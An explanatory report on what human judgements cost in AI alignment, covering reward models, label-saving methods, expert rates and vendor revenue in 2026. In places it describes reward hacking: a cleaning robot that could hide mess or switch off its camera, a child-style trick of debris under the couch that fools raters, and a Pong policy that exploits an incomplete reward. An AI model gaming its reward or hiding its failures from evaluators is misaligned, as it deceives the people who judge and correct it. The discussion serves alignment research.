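# The cost of human judgement in AI alignment, and how to train with fewer human labels

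## Why reinforcement learning needs so many human judgements

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Much of it relies on people judging how well a system did, and developers train the system on those judgements. Judging takes time, costs money, and sometimes requires people with rare knowledge. These demands are hardest to meet in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, because such a system can use far more judgements than people can supply.

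Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule that takes in a situation and returns an *action*. An action might be one arm movement for a cleaning robot, and is the next piece of text or a whole reply for a chatbot. After an action, or at the end of an attempt (an *episode*), the policy receives a number called the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and the process repeats.

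Reinforcement learning needs many trials. A reward grades what the policy did but doesn't show what would have been better, so the only way to find out is to try something else and compare. Rewards also tend to come late. If a robot chooses among four movements ten times before anyone grades the result, it can go through 4^10, or 1,048,576, different sequences, and one grade at the end doesn't show which of the ten choices led to it. Practical algorithms don't try every sequence, but runs of millions of steps are common. This hardly matters in a video game, because the game computes the score automatically at no cost and a computer can play for hours on end.

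### Goals that come without a score

Most of what people want from AI is not like a video game in this respect, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) starts from that contrast. The cleaning robot used as a running example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) shows the difficulty. The designer wants a robot whose work would please the user after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula. A formula for visible dirt is easy to write, but a robot can score well on it by covering a mess with something opaque or by switching off its own camera. The robot should also throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone, a distinction that depends on whether somebody wants the object back.

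A policy learns slowly when it is rewarded only for final success, so designers often add rewards for progress along the way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that these added signals may reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but is worth nothing in itself. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy exploits such a gap between the written reward and the intended goal.

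People could instead demonstrate the task and let the system infer the goal from what they do. Kaufmann and colleagues list several reasons why this only partly works. Good demonstrations have to exist, a learner that imitates its teacher struggles to do better than the teacher, and many different goals can explain the same demonstration. People also often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. Judging a task is easier than doing it, so someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell which of two backflips was cleaner.

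A *query* is one question put to a person about an AI system's behaviour, and a *label* is the recorded answer, whoever or whatever supplies it. A *comparison* is a query about which of two behaviours or responses is better. The *label budget* is the number of labels a project has, or the money it has for them.

### What judging every step would take

Suppose a training run lasts 10 million steps and a person scores each step in one second. Scoring the whole run would take 10,000,000 / 3,600, or about 2,780 hours, which is about sixteen months of work at 40 hours a week. A real rater would be slower and would get tired. Training runs also fail, and when developers change a setting and start over, the new policy does different things that have to be scored too.

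Now suppose the person answers 700 comparisons at four seconds each. That takes about 47 minutes, less than a three-thousandth of the time. Experiments in 2017 trained simulated robots on roughly 700 comparisons.

Ten million scores cover every step of the run, but if each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, 700 comparisons cover at most 35,000 steps, or 0.35% of it. Each two-way answer also gives at most one bit of information, so the whole set holds at most 700 bits, about what 88 characters of plain text take up on a disk. The policy still needs a reward for each of the remaining steps, and those rewards have to be predicted. Whether 47 minutes of judging can replace sixteen months of it therefore depends on how good the predictions are and whether they stay good as the policy changes.

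### The loop in outline

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, is the usual way of organising this. In its common form it runs as follows.

1. The current policy acts, and the software records what it did.
2. The software turns some of the recorded behaviour into queries, most often comparisons.
3. People answer the queries, and their answers become labels.
4. Developers train a *reward model* on the labels. This is a second model, which predicts how people would judge behaviour that nobody has looked at.
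5. The policy trains against the predicted rewards for as many steps as the computers can manage, with no person involved.
6. The policy now behaves differently, so the developers return to step 1 and collect fresh labels.

The saving comes from step 5, because a reward model can grade millions of steps for the price of the electricity. The reward model also lets training continue without waiting for a person's answer, so nobody has to be present all the time. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this essential to making the method practical.

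Labelling costs recur at step 6. The reward model learned from the behaviour of an earlier policy, and as training continues, the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. Some projects go through the loop only once, but those that repeat it have to pay for new labels each time.

### An early statement of the problem

Learning from human feedback is older than the worry about alignment. Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to two groups who independently proposed, in 2011, to infer a system's objective from preferences between behaviours. They also cite work from 2009 and earlier in which people gave the rewards directly. *Efficient feedback*, a short essay by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at UC Berkeley, makes the case for treating the cost of feedback as an obstacle to alignment. The essay is undated, but it is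 listed in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index he last edited on 2 February 2016, so it probably dates from late 2015 or early 2016. A companion post, *Research directions in AI control*, lists the efficient use of human feedback as one of four promising research directions and says that the scarcity of feedback "may be a serious bottleneck".

Labelling is economical in image classification because people label a collection of pictures once, and any number of research groups can train any number of models on it. Christiano asked why the same approach fails for a system that answers questions.

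Rewarding the system for matching a database of human-written answers is a poor substitute for human judgements, because it gives no credit to good answers that the human did not write. It also pushes the system to imitate people even where it would do better to use stiff, formulaic language or admit that it does not know something any person would know. And in real conversations, users respond to the system's mistakes with follow-up questions that no database of ordinary human conversation contains.

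Scoring the system's own answers avoids these problems but creates a new expense. Each score applies to a particular answer, and a different system, or the same system after another week of training, gives different answers, so people have to keep scoring. Christiano may have overstated this a little, since a reward model trained on one system's answers can be of some use for another's. The essay contains no measurements of how well old labels carry over.

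It does contain three remedies:

- **A learned evaluator.** Train a second model to predict the human ratings, and use its predictions to train the question-answering system, with the two training processes running side by side. This is the reward model of the RLHF loop. Christiano thought the idea straightforward and expected that making it work well would be hard.
- **Active learning.** Let the learner choose the cases that people label, so that their time goes to the most informative ones instead of a random sample.
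- **Semi-supervised learning.** Combine the few judged cases with the much larger stock of data that nobody has judged.

Researchers in the established fields of active and semi-supervised learning usually assume that labelled data of every kind are scarce. In alignment, the developer of a question-answering system may have plenty of ordinary labelled data and lack only human judgements of the system's current behaviour.

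Christiano also argued for comparisons over scores because a rater's standards ought to rise as a system improves. An answer that deserves eight out of ten in the first week may deserve five in the tenth, and someone then has to readjust the scale. A judgement that one answer is better than another stays true however good the later answers get.

### Reward on only some of the episodes

A few months later, in June 2016, Amodei and colleagues, including Christiano, named the problem and gave it a formal setting. They classified the ways an AI system might cause accidents by what had gone wrong in its design. In one group of cases, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to check it, such as asking a person, but checking often is impractical. They called the task of getting safe behaviour under that limit *scalable oversight*. Many people now use the term more broadly,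 to include cases where human judgement is unreliable as well as scarce.

The formal setting is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. It is ordinary reinforcement learning except that the agent (the policy at work in its environment) sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or steps, though it is still evaluated on all of them. In the random version, the agent sees the reward on a random subset. In the active version, which Amodei and colleagues found more interesting, the agent can request the reward where it would learn the most from seeing it, and the aim is to keep both the number of requests and the total training time low.

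They set a baseline for any method to beat, which is to throw away the episodes without a visible reward and learn from the rest. If an ordinary algorithm needs 100,000 episodes to learn a task, and the reward is visible on only 10% of episodes, the baseline must run about a million episodes to collect 100,000 rewards. It takes ten times as long and saves no labels. A method can only save labels by learning from the 900,000 unlabelled episodes as well.

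Amodei and colleagues suggested several ways for an agent to learn when only some episodes have reward labels. The agent can train a reward predictor on the labelled episodes and use it to fill in the missing rewards, giving less weight to predictions it is unsure of. It can combine that predictor with active learning, for instance by identifying striking events and asking for the reward at those moments. The other suggestions rely on unlabelled episodes still showing what happened after each action, though not whether the result was good. The agent can use these episodes to learn how its environment works, or to improve its estimates of which situations lead to which. It then needs labels only to learn which outcomes people like.

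Stand-ins that are easier to measure than the true reward can help too. Suppose the true reward for the cleaning robot is the result of a long, detailed inspection. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts that result fairly well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts the answer. It could then train mostly on dirt checks, sometimes on answers to the question, and only rarely on inspections. It would also have to learn when each stand-in fails.

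All of this was a proposal. The paper lists experiments to run, starting with simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart with the reward shown on a random 10% of episodes, and then Atari games, where the agent might work out the scoring rules from a few well-chosen requests. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the setting's name to Christiano, find the name less common in recent work, and count the setting as part of RLHF.

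### Expensive judgements and impossible ones

Amodei and colleagues also claimed that the approach may encourage honesty. If a robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's happy reaction no longer indicates the true reward. The robot relies on that reaction as easily obtained feedback, so it has a reason not to hide the mess.

The argument works only if the detailed inspection covers places where a mess could be hidden. In episode 33 of AXRP (2024), an interview podcast on AI safety, the AI researcher Scott Emmons described what happens otherwise. A child who has to clean the house, but would rather play, sweeps debris under the couch. The parents see a tidy room and judge it cleaner than it is. Their label is wrong, and asking them for it more often would not help.

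Some judgements are expensive to get right, and others nobody can make correctly at any price. People often merge these two problems, but they are separate. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* is about the second. For example, a model that gives health advice might become able to improve on anything people can demonstrate or even reliably recognise as better. The border between the two problems is less sharp than it looks. Someone who reads no Finnish cannot grade a translation into Finnish, but a developer can pay a Finnish speaker to do it. Money does not solve the problem when no living specialist can follow the research plan being judged.

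This report is about human judgements that are expensive, and it discusses mistaken judgements only where the mistakes change what a label costs or is worth. Mistakes raise the cost when a project has to replace *weak labels*, which are cheap but wrong more often, with *expert labels* from people who know enough to judge the case well. Their effect on a label's worth depends on how the errors arise. If three raters each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote errs about 10% of the time, so tripling the spending roughly halves the error. But if debris is hidden under the couch and none of the three looks there, they will all wrongly judge the room clean. More labels with the same error only make the reward model more confident that hiding debris counts as cleaning.

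## What a human judgement costs

A person needs 47 minutes to make 700 quick comparisons of robot movements, which costs less than $12 at $15 an hour. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour may need 20 minutes to judge one answer to a legal question, which costs $133. Most of this difference comes from how long each judgement takes and the rater's hourly rate. A project also pays to find raters, check their work, ask some questions more than once, and wait for the answers.

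### The parts of the price

The cost of a human label includes recruiting the person who provides it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, follows an unemployed marketing writer under the pseudonym Katya. Before she could work for Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, she had to pass an interview with an AI, sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Each of her tasks took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results, which added to the cost. The project stopped two days after she started and was later cancelled. When a project ends early, the whole cost of recruitment is spread over however few labels it produced.

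Waiting for new labels costs money when training cannot continue without them, for instance because the policy has changed since people last judged it. The cost is small if the developers can use their computers for other work in the meantime, and large if the computers sit idle.

People also make mistakes and disagree, so many projects put the same query to several raters. When three raters decide a two-way comparison by majority vote, the third vote matters only if the first two disagree. If each rater independently errs 20% of the time, this happens in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of comparisons. A project that asks the third rater only in those cases gets the same verdicts from an average of 2.32 answers per query instead of 3.

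The cost per usable label, C, is the total bill divided by the number of labels that survive:

C = [k × (w × t / 60 + q) + (F + D) / N] / u

- N is the number of queries, and k the average number of answers to each.
- w is the price of an hour of a rater's time, and t the minutes per answer.
- q is the cost of checking one answer.
- F is what the whole project spends on recruiting and training raters, and D what it loses by waiting.
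- u is the share of queries that end in a label good enough to use.

Here are two projects with wages as their only cost. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Quick comparisons | Expert comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Time per answer | 5 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Hourly wage | $15 | $170 |
| Hours of work | 28 | 6,667 |
| Wages per answer | 2 cents | $56.67 |
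| Total wages | about $420 | about $1.13 million |

The expert project costs 2,720 times as much. The higher wage accounts for a factor of 11, and the longer time per answer for a factor of 240. A project that wants cheaper expert labels would therefore save more by asking questions an expert can settle in five minutes than by negotiating a lower wage.

The expert project also has other costs, again with invented numbers. Two experts answer each query, and a reviewer paid at the same rate spends five minutes on each answer, which costs $14.17. Recruitment costs $50,000, or $2.50 per query. A fifth of the queries yield no usable label because the experts disagree or the question is flawed. The cost per usable label is then [2 × (56.67 + 14.17) + 2.50] / 0.8, or about $180, more than three times the wages for one answer. If 1,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each also stand idle for a week, that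 adds $336,000, or $21 per usable label.

For the quick comparisons, waiting for labels can cost far more than the raters' wages. Leaving the same chips idle for half a day costs $24,000, nearly sixty times what the raters earn, so the price per label should matter very little to a team in that position compared with how soon the labels arrive.

### Rates in 2026

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, all to train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes these as the top rates for particular openings and gives an average of $110 an hour at Mercor that month. The highest published figure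 is probably the $1,000 an hour in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

Typical rates are much lower. On 5 December 2026 the median of 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms was $50 an hour, with a typical range of $35 to $150, by the count in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, the front page of a job board. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gives the median rate on each platform by field:

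| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

The median advertised rate for lawyers, even on the best-paying platform, is about a third of the $400 that made the news. Differences in where platforms hire explain only part of the spread within each field. Even among jobs open to US residents, in a category that combines law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Advertised rates also don't show whether higher-paid lawyers make better judgements.

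### What the laboratory pays

AI laboratories pay more for human judgement than the workers receive, because most laboratories buy it through companies such as Mercor. Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Two-thirds of the half-year's revenue would be roughly $410 million.

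At that ratio, a laboratory pays about $255 for each hour that earns a physicist $170, and $1.7 million for the expert project's $1.13 million in wages. The mark-up may grow. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and 茄子 reports that the company expects 56% by 2030. At that margin, the physicist's hour would cost the laboratory about $386, if contractors' pay is nearly all of the remaining cost and their rates stay the same.

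Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of an August New York Times article. That is about $930 a week each, or eight to nine hours of work at October's average of $110 an hour. This estimate is rough because it mixes figures from two months, but it is consistent with EconoTimes's caution that a high advertised rate doesn't mean steady hours.

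Demand has kept rising. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's gross revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October, up from $2 billion in June. The Information reported that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, reached nearly $1 billion a year in revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January.

### Finding a task the model fails

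Experts also write the tasks on which a model trains, and a task is of little use if the model already does it well. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (2025), The Information quoted a linguistics expert who had helped train OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The expert could find three or four tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that GPT-5 couldn't.

Suppose, for illustration, that such an expert works 20 hours a week at $100 an hour. A useful task would then have cost $500 to $667 with o3 and $1,000 to $2,000 with GPT-5. The hourly rate is the same, but t in the formula has gone up because most of the expert's time now goes into questions the model gets right.

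This evidence comes from one person in one field, and models have improved since GPT-5 came out in summer 2025. It also concerns short questions that stump a model, and someone who can no longer write those may still find faults in a long piece of the model's work. But the linguist is probably not the only one with this trouble.

### The case that human data is the main cost of training

Given such prices, human data might be what limits AI progress. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that it will be if present trends continue. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

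1. Recent advances depend on *post-training*, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large mass of text. This stage relies heavily on data that people have written or labelled, often experts.
2. The revenue of data-labelling companies is a fair measure of what AI developers spend on such data.
3. The computing cost of a model's final training run is the right thing to compare it with.
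4. In 2024 the labelling companies' revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the leading models' final runs.
5. Spending on labels is growing much faster than spending on that computing.
6. Human data is therefore the main marginal cost of training a frontier model, and will become the bottleneck.

The ratio of 3.1 depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Zhu and Kang used the total cost of the final training runs of six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. They say they left out the cost of building data centres and the cost of earlier research. The research is most of the expense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the costs of AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic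 data and basic research.

If final runs took the same tenth of the budget at every developer, the ratio of labelling costs to computing costs would fall from 3.1 to 0.31 once all research computing was counted, so computing would cost about three times as much as labels. That extrapolates from one company in one year, and Epoch AI based its estimate on press reports of OpenAI's total spending. A cruder comparison needs no extrapolation. Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, had revenue of about $870 million from all its customers in 2024, and OpenAI spent nearly six times that on research computing.

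Vendor revenue is an imperfect numerator too. It covers everything a vendor sold that year to anyone, while the denominator covers only six models. Labels that a laboratory bought for a smaller model, an abandoned experiment or testing a finished product raise the numerator but not the denominator. Unrelated customers account for a small share of Mercor's revenue, if the 91% from 2026 is any guide, but this may not be true of the other vendors. Vendor revenue also leaves out the labels that laboratories collect with their own staff or through people they hire directly, which makes the numerator too low.

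The growth figures are harder to accept. Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs rose by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the labelling figure largely to Mercor's growth from $1 million to $100 million a year. But a rise of $99 million can't account for an 88-fold increase in a total that includes Scale AI's $870 million. The factor of 88 looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth factors, in which a small firm counts as much as a large one. Zhu and Kang do not expect such rates to continue.

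Zhu and Kang also estimate data costs for two models whose developers published the amount of training data. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning and $500,000 of computing. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database commands, used about 600 samples and $360 of computing. At the same price per sample, its data would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang note that even at $10 per sample, the data would cost about 3 times as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

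Whether $100 per data point is reasonable depends on the kind of data. It buys 35 minutes of a physicist's time at $170 an hour, which is plausible for a hard problem with a worked answer. A five-second comparison costs two cents in wages. The data and the computing would cost the same at $3.57 per sample for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL, so in both cases the data would cost less than the computing with quick labels but more with expert ones. But the $100 is what the data would cost if people had made it, as Zhu and Kang say of MiniMax-M1, not what anyone paid. Developers can also copy answers from another model. And they can use a problem with a known answer in many training runs, whereas the calculation includes its full price in the cost of one.

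### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes the opposite view. Greenblatt thinks spending on people who make or label individual data points is neither very high nor growing very fast, and is small beside what companies spend on researchers and, above all, on computing for experiments. Greenblatt separates this spending from research on how to make better data. Someone who develops a better way of filtering web text, for example, is doing research and hardly needs to understand any single document.

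Greenblatt gives three further reasons to doubt that expert labels drive progress. First, AI systems are good at producing training data, and Greenblatt credits them and research with most of the improvement in the simulated tasks models practise on. Second, most labelling requires decent general judgement, not more knowledge than the model has. Third, skills seem to carry over between fields. Anthropic does not appear to hire many mathematicians or cybersecurity experts as labellers, yet its models are good at both subjects and improving. Greenblatt concedes that this may depend on having labels in some other field.

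Greenblatt estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on experts who make or label data were fixed at about $100 million a year.

Greenblatt's cap would be a severe cut. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide for recruiters, cites Time magazine for spending of roughly $1 billion a year on human data at each major laboratory. Model makers paid Mercor alone about $560 million in six months of 2026, which is more than the cap would let five companies together spend on all vendors in a year. These figures also cast doubt on the claim that direct spending is growing slowly, though Mercor may have grown partly by taking business from other vendors.

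They fit the claim about relative size much better. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI compiled. A billion dollars of human data would be about a tenth of total spending and a quarter of training spending. Anthropic's spending on computing has since risen sharply, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that computing and infrastructure took nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so it isn't a measure of the research budget, but spending on human data would have to grow very quickly to remain the same share of the total.

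The evidence on transfer is weaker. In mathematics and cybersecurity, a computer can often check the result, such as whether a proof holds or an attack on a test system works, so a model can improve by trial and error without anyone's opinion. 凤凰网 contrasts these fields with financial analysis and advertising copy, which have no objective test. Good results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would learn to write a legal brief without lawyers to judge it.

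The 25% figure is Greenblatt's judgement and isn't based on a calculation. A budget share could not establish it, because an input can be cheap and still hard to do without. The figure also doesn't imply that laboratories are wasting their money. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing could rationally pay another $900 million for human data to avoid a slowdown of even 10%.

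Much of the disagreement arises because the figures address different questions. Zhu and Kang's ratio is most relevant to a developer repeating a known recipe, who pays for the final run and the data but skips most of the experiments. Even that developer might copy the data from a stronger model. A frontier laboratory has to pay for the experiments, so Greenblatt is very probably right that human data is a minor part of its budget. But Greenblatt's estimate concerns the speed of AI progress in general, and doesn't cover how many judgements a developer needs to find out whether a particular system behaves as people intend.

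### Scarce at any price

The expert project's $1.7 million would be a large expense for a university group. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in less than half an hour. For a laboratory of this size, expert judgement is scarce because few people can provide it and their time is limited.

Suppose only 200 people in the world can judge a narrow kind of research plan, and each will give five hours a week. At 20 minutes per answer, they produce 3,000 answers a week, so 20,000 queries take nearly seven weeks, or more than thirteen if two experts have to answer each one. By then the policy may have changed enough that some of the answers describe behaviour it no longer shows. Higher pay might persuade some of the 200 to give ten hours a week, but training another specialist takes years.

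## Learning a reward model so that people judge only a sample

If 200 specialists can give only 3,000 answers a week, they will never see most of what a policy does in training. A reward model is trained on their answers and then grades the rest of the behaviour. It is usually a neural network that takes in one step of behaviour (for a chatbot, a prompt and a whole reply) and returns a number, the predicted reward.

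One answer can affect the reward for many steps because the network doesn't store a separate reward for each. Suppose people compare short clips of a simulated robot and keep choosing the one where it moves further right. Fitted to those choices, the network gives a high reward to every later step with rightward speed, including millions of steps that nobody watched. This works as long as the unwatched steps resemble the watched ones.

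### From choices to numbers

A comparison yields a choice, but the policy needs a number. Most projects connect the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R_B − R_A)]

The probability is 50% when the sums are equal and rises with the difference between them. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

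Training adjusts the network to make the collected labels as probable as possible by minimising the total loss, where the loss for each label is −ln P(the answer the person gave). Suppose R_A is 1.2 and R_B is 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and training widens the gap between the two sums a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training pushes the sums the other way more than twice as hard, because the network had given that answer a lower probability.

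The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the result, and developers usually rescale the rewards before training a policy on them. Because the formula also uses only the sum over each clip, one comparison can't show which of 25 steps made a clip better. The network can learn this only from many clips that mix good and bad steps differently.

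### The 2017 experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this method could train modern neural networks affordably. They used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true reward from the policy. Contractors who didn't know the algorithm read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips, and picked the clip in which better things happened. They could also call a tie or say they couldn't tell. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and the policy kept training while they answered.

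With 700 labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 human labels each, and the results were mixed. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the policy improved a lot but never matched one trained on the true score. The experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the policies did. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%.

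The researchers also used the method to train behaviours that nobody had written a reward for. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, which they answered in under an hour.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labelling, based on five hours at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further reductions in labelling would soon matter little, because computing already cost nearly as much. That conclusion holds for labels that anyone can give, but if each label takes an expert 20 minutes and costs $56.67 in wages, 5,000 labels would cost about $283,000.

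The researchers repeated the experiments with a *simulated rater*, a program that looked up the true reward of both clips and always chose the higher. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On most of the games, human labels did as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched a simulated rater that gave 40% fewer labels. The researchers suspected that human labels did worse because of slips, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that bunched the labels in a few stretches of training. To allow for slips, they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. If the reward sums of two clips differ by 10, this assumption reduces the loss from one wrong key press from about 10 to about 3.

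Labels from people worked better than labels from the program on two tasks. In one, the contractors had instructions to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright, which proved a useful hint. In the other, the racing game Enduro, they gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead, while the game gives points only for passing it. But each human result is a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks. Much of the later research on reducing labels relies on simulated raters, so real people would probably need to answer more queries than it reports.

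### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time, always with simulated labels.

In the full method, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and asked people to judge the pairs on which the three predictions differed most. Disagreement served as a simple *acquisition function*, a formula that scores how useful an answer would be. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way produced a worse policy than choosing them at random, and the researchers called their formula a crude approximation.

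Having raters compare single frames instead of clips gave much worse results for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Raters needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that their time grew in proportion to its length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which this initial step no longer took up most of the rating time.

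Fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to exact scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the games. This gives some support to Christiano's earlier argument for comparisons, though for a different reason. The rater was simulated, so its standards didn't drift. Exact scores probably did worse on the robotics tasks because they varied so widely in size that the network struggled to predict them.

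Training sometimes failed when the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and there were no new labels to correct it.

### Getting more from each label

An untrained robot twitches at random, so it learns very little when a person compares two clips of its movements. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps before the first query. During that time, the robot is rewarded only for novelty, measured as the distance between its current state and the most similar states it has already visited. The first clips that people see then show a variety of movements.

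PEBBLE also keeps old experience. The learning algorithms of 2017 discarded experience after using it, partly because every change to the reward model made stored rewards outdated. PEBBLE recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, which takes computing time but no labels.

On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated labels performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A re-implementation of the 2017 method got 2,100 labels and still did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE therefore saved more than a third of the labels, but the experiment can't show how much more. The researchers also taught a robot to backflip with 50 labels they gave themselves, compared with 900 in 2017, though nobody measured whether the two backflips were equally good.

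*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also uses the reward model's own predictions as labels. It takes pairs of clips that nobody has judged and labels a pair when the reward model gives at least a 99% probability that a person would prefer one particular clip (99.9% on some tasks). In the Bradley-Terry formula, 99% corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between the two clips' summed rewards. SURF also crops clips at random and keeps the label, on the assumption that a person who prefers one clip would usually prefer a slightly shorter piece of it too.

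On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF did as well with 400 simulated labels as training on the true reward. PEBBLE needed 2,500, about six times as many. Adding labels that the model already predicted with 99% confidence helped even without the cropping. SURF's advantage was largest when there were only 50 or 100 real labels. Lowering the confidence threshold to 95% made the results worse, presumably because more of the model's labels were wrong.

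Unlabelled behaviour can help even when its labels are guessed much more crudely. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm on about 8,000 recorded episodes per task. They marked every step of 16 to 47 successful episodes as solved or not solved, and labelled every step of the unjudged episodes as a failure, though some were successes. The resulting policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, and marking eight times as many episodes improved them very little. Without the unjudged episodes, results were much less reliable.

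However, the label count excludes another 59 to 101 episodes per task that the researchers marked to choose among versions of the reward model. That is more than they had used for training. The saving also depended on the learning algorithm. A second algorithm scored reasonably well on two of the four tasks with the true reward but failed completely with a learned one.

A reward model can also learn from labels collected for earlier tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) first trains a reward model on ten other robot-arm tasks. This pretraining aims for starting weights that need only a few adjustments, based on a handful of comparisons, to give good predictions on a new task. Whenever new labels arrive, the software returns to those weights and refits them to all the labels for the new task. The method was tested on six unfamiliar tasks and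 reached nearly 100% success on almost all of them, with a twentieth of the labels used in the PEBBLE experiments.

The factor of 20 is relative to the largest label budget in those experiments, which may be more than PEBBLE needed. It also leaves out the labels for the ten earlier tasks. A program generated these for free from known rewards, but an organisation that had to buy them would recover the expense only over many new tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would be better for a very different task. Even on similar tasks, pretraining sometimes hindered learning. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, but the pretrained reward model gave more reward for grasping the handle first.

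Hejna and Sadigh also tested their method on real people, who often couldn't answer the queries because pairs chosen for disagreement between reward models tended to look identical. Some differed only slightly in the angle of a joint, for instance. The researchers let people skip such pairs and mixed in more random ones. Simulated raters never have this difficulty, which is another reason to doubt that savings measured with them carry over in full to people.

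SURF's factor of 6 and the factor of 20 here are both savings relative to PEBBLE. Neither experiment combined the two methods, so the factors can't be multiplied to get a combined saving.

### When the policy exploits the reward model's errors

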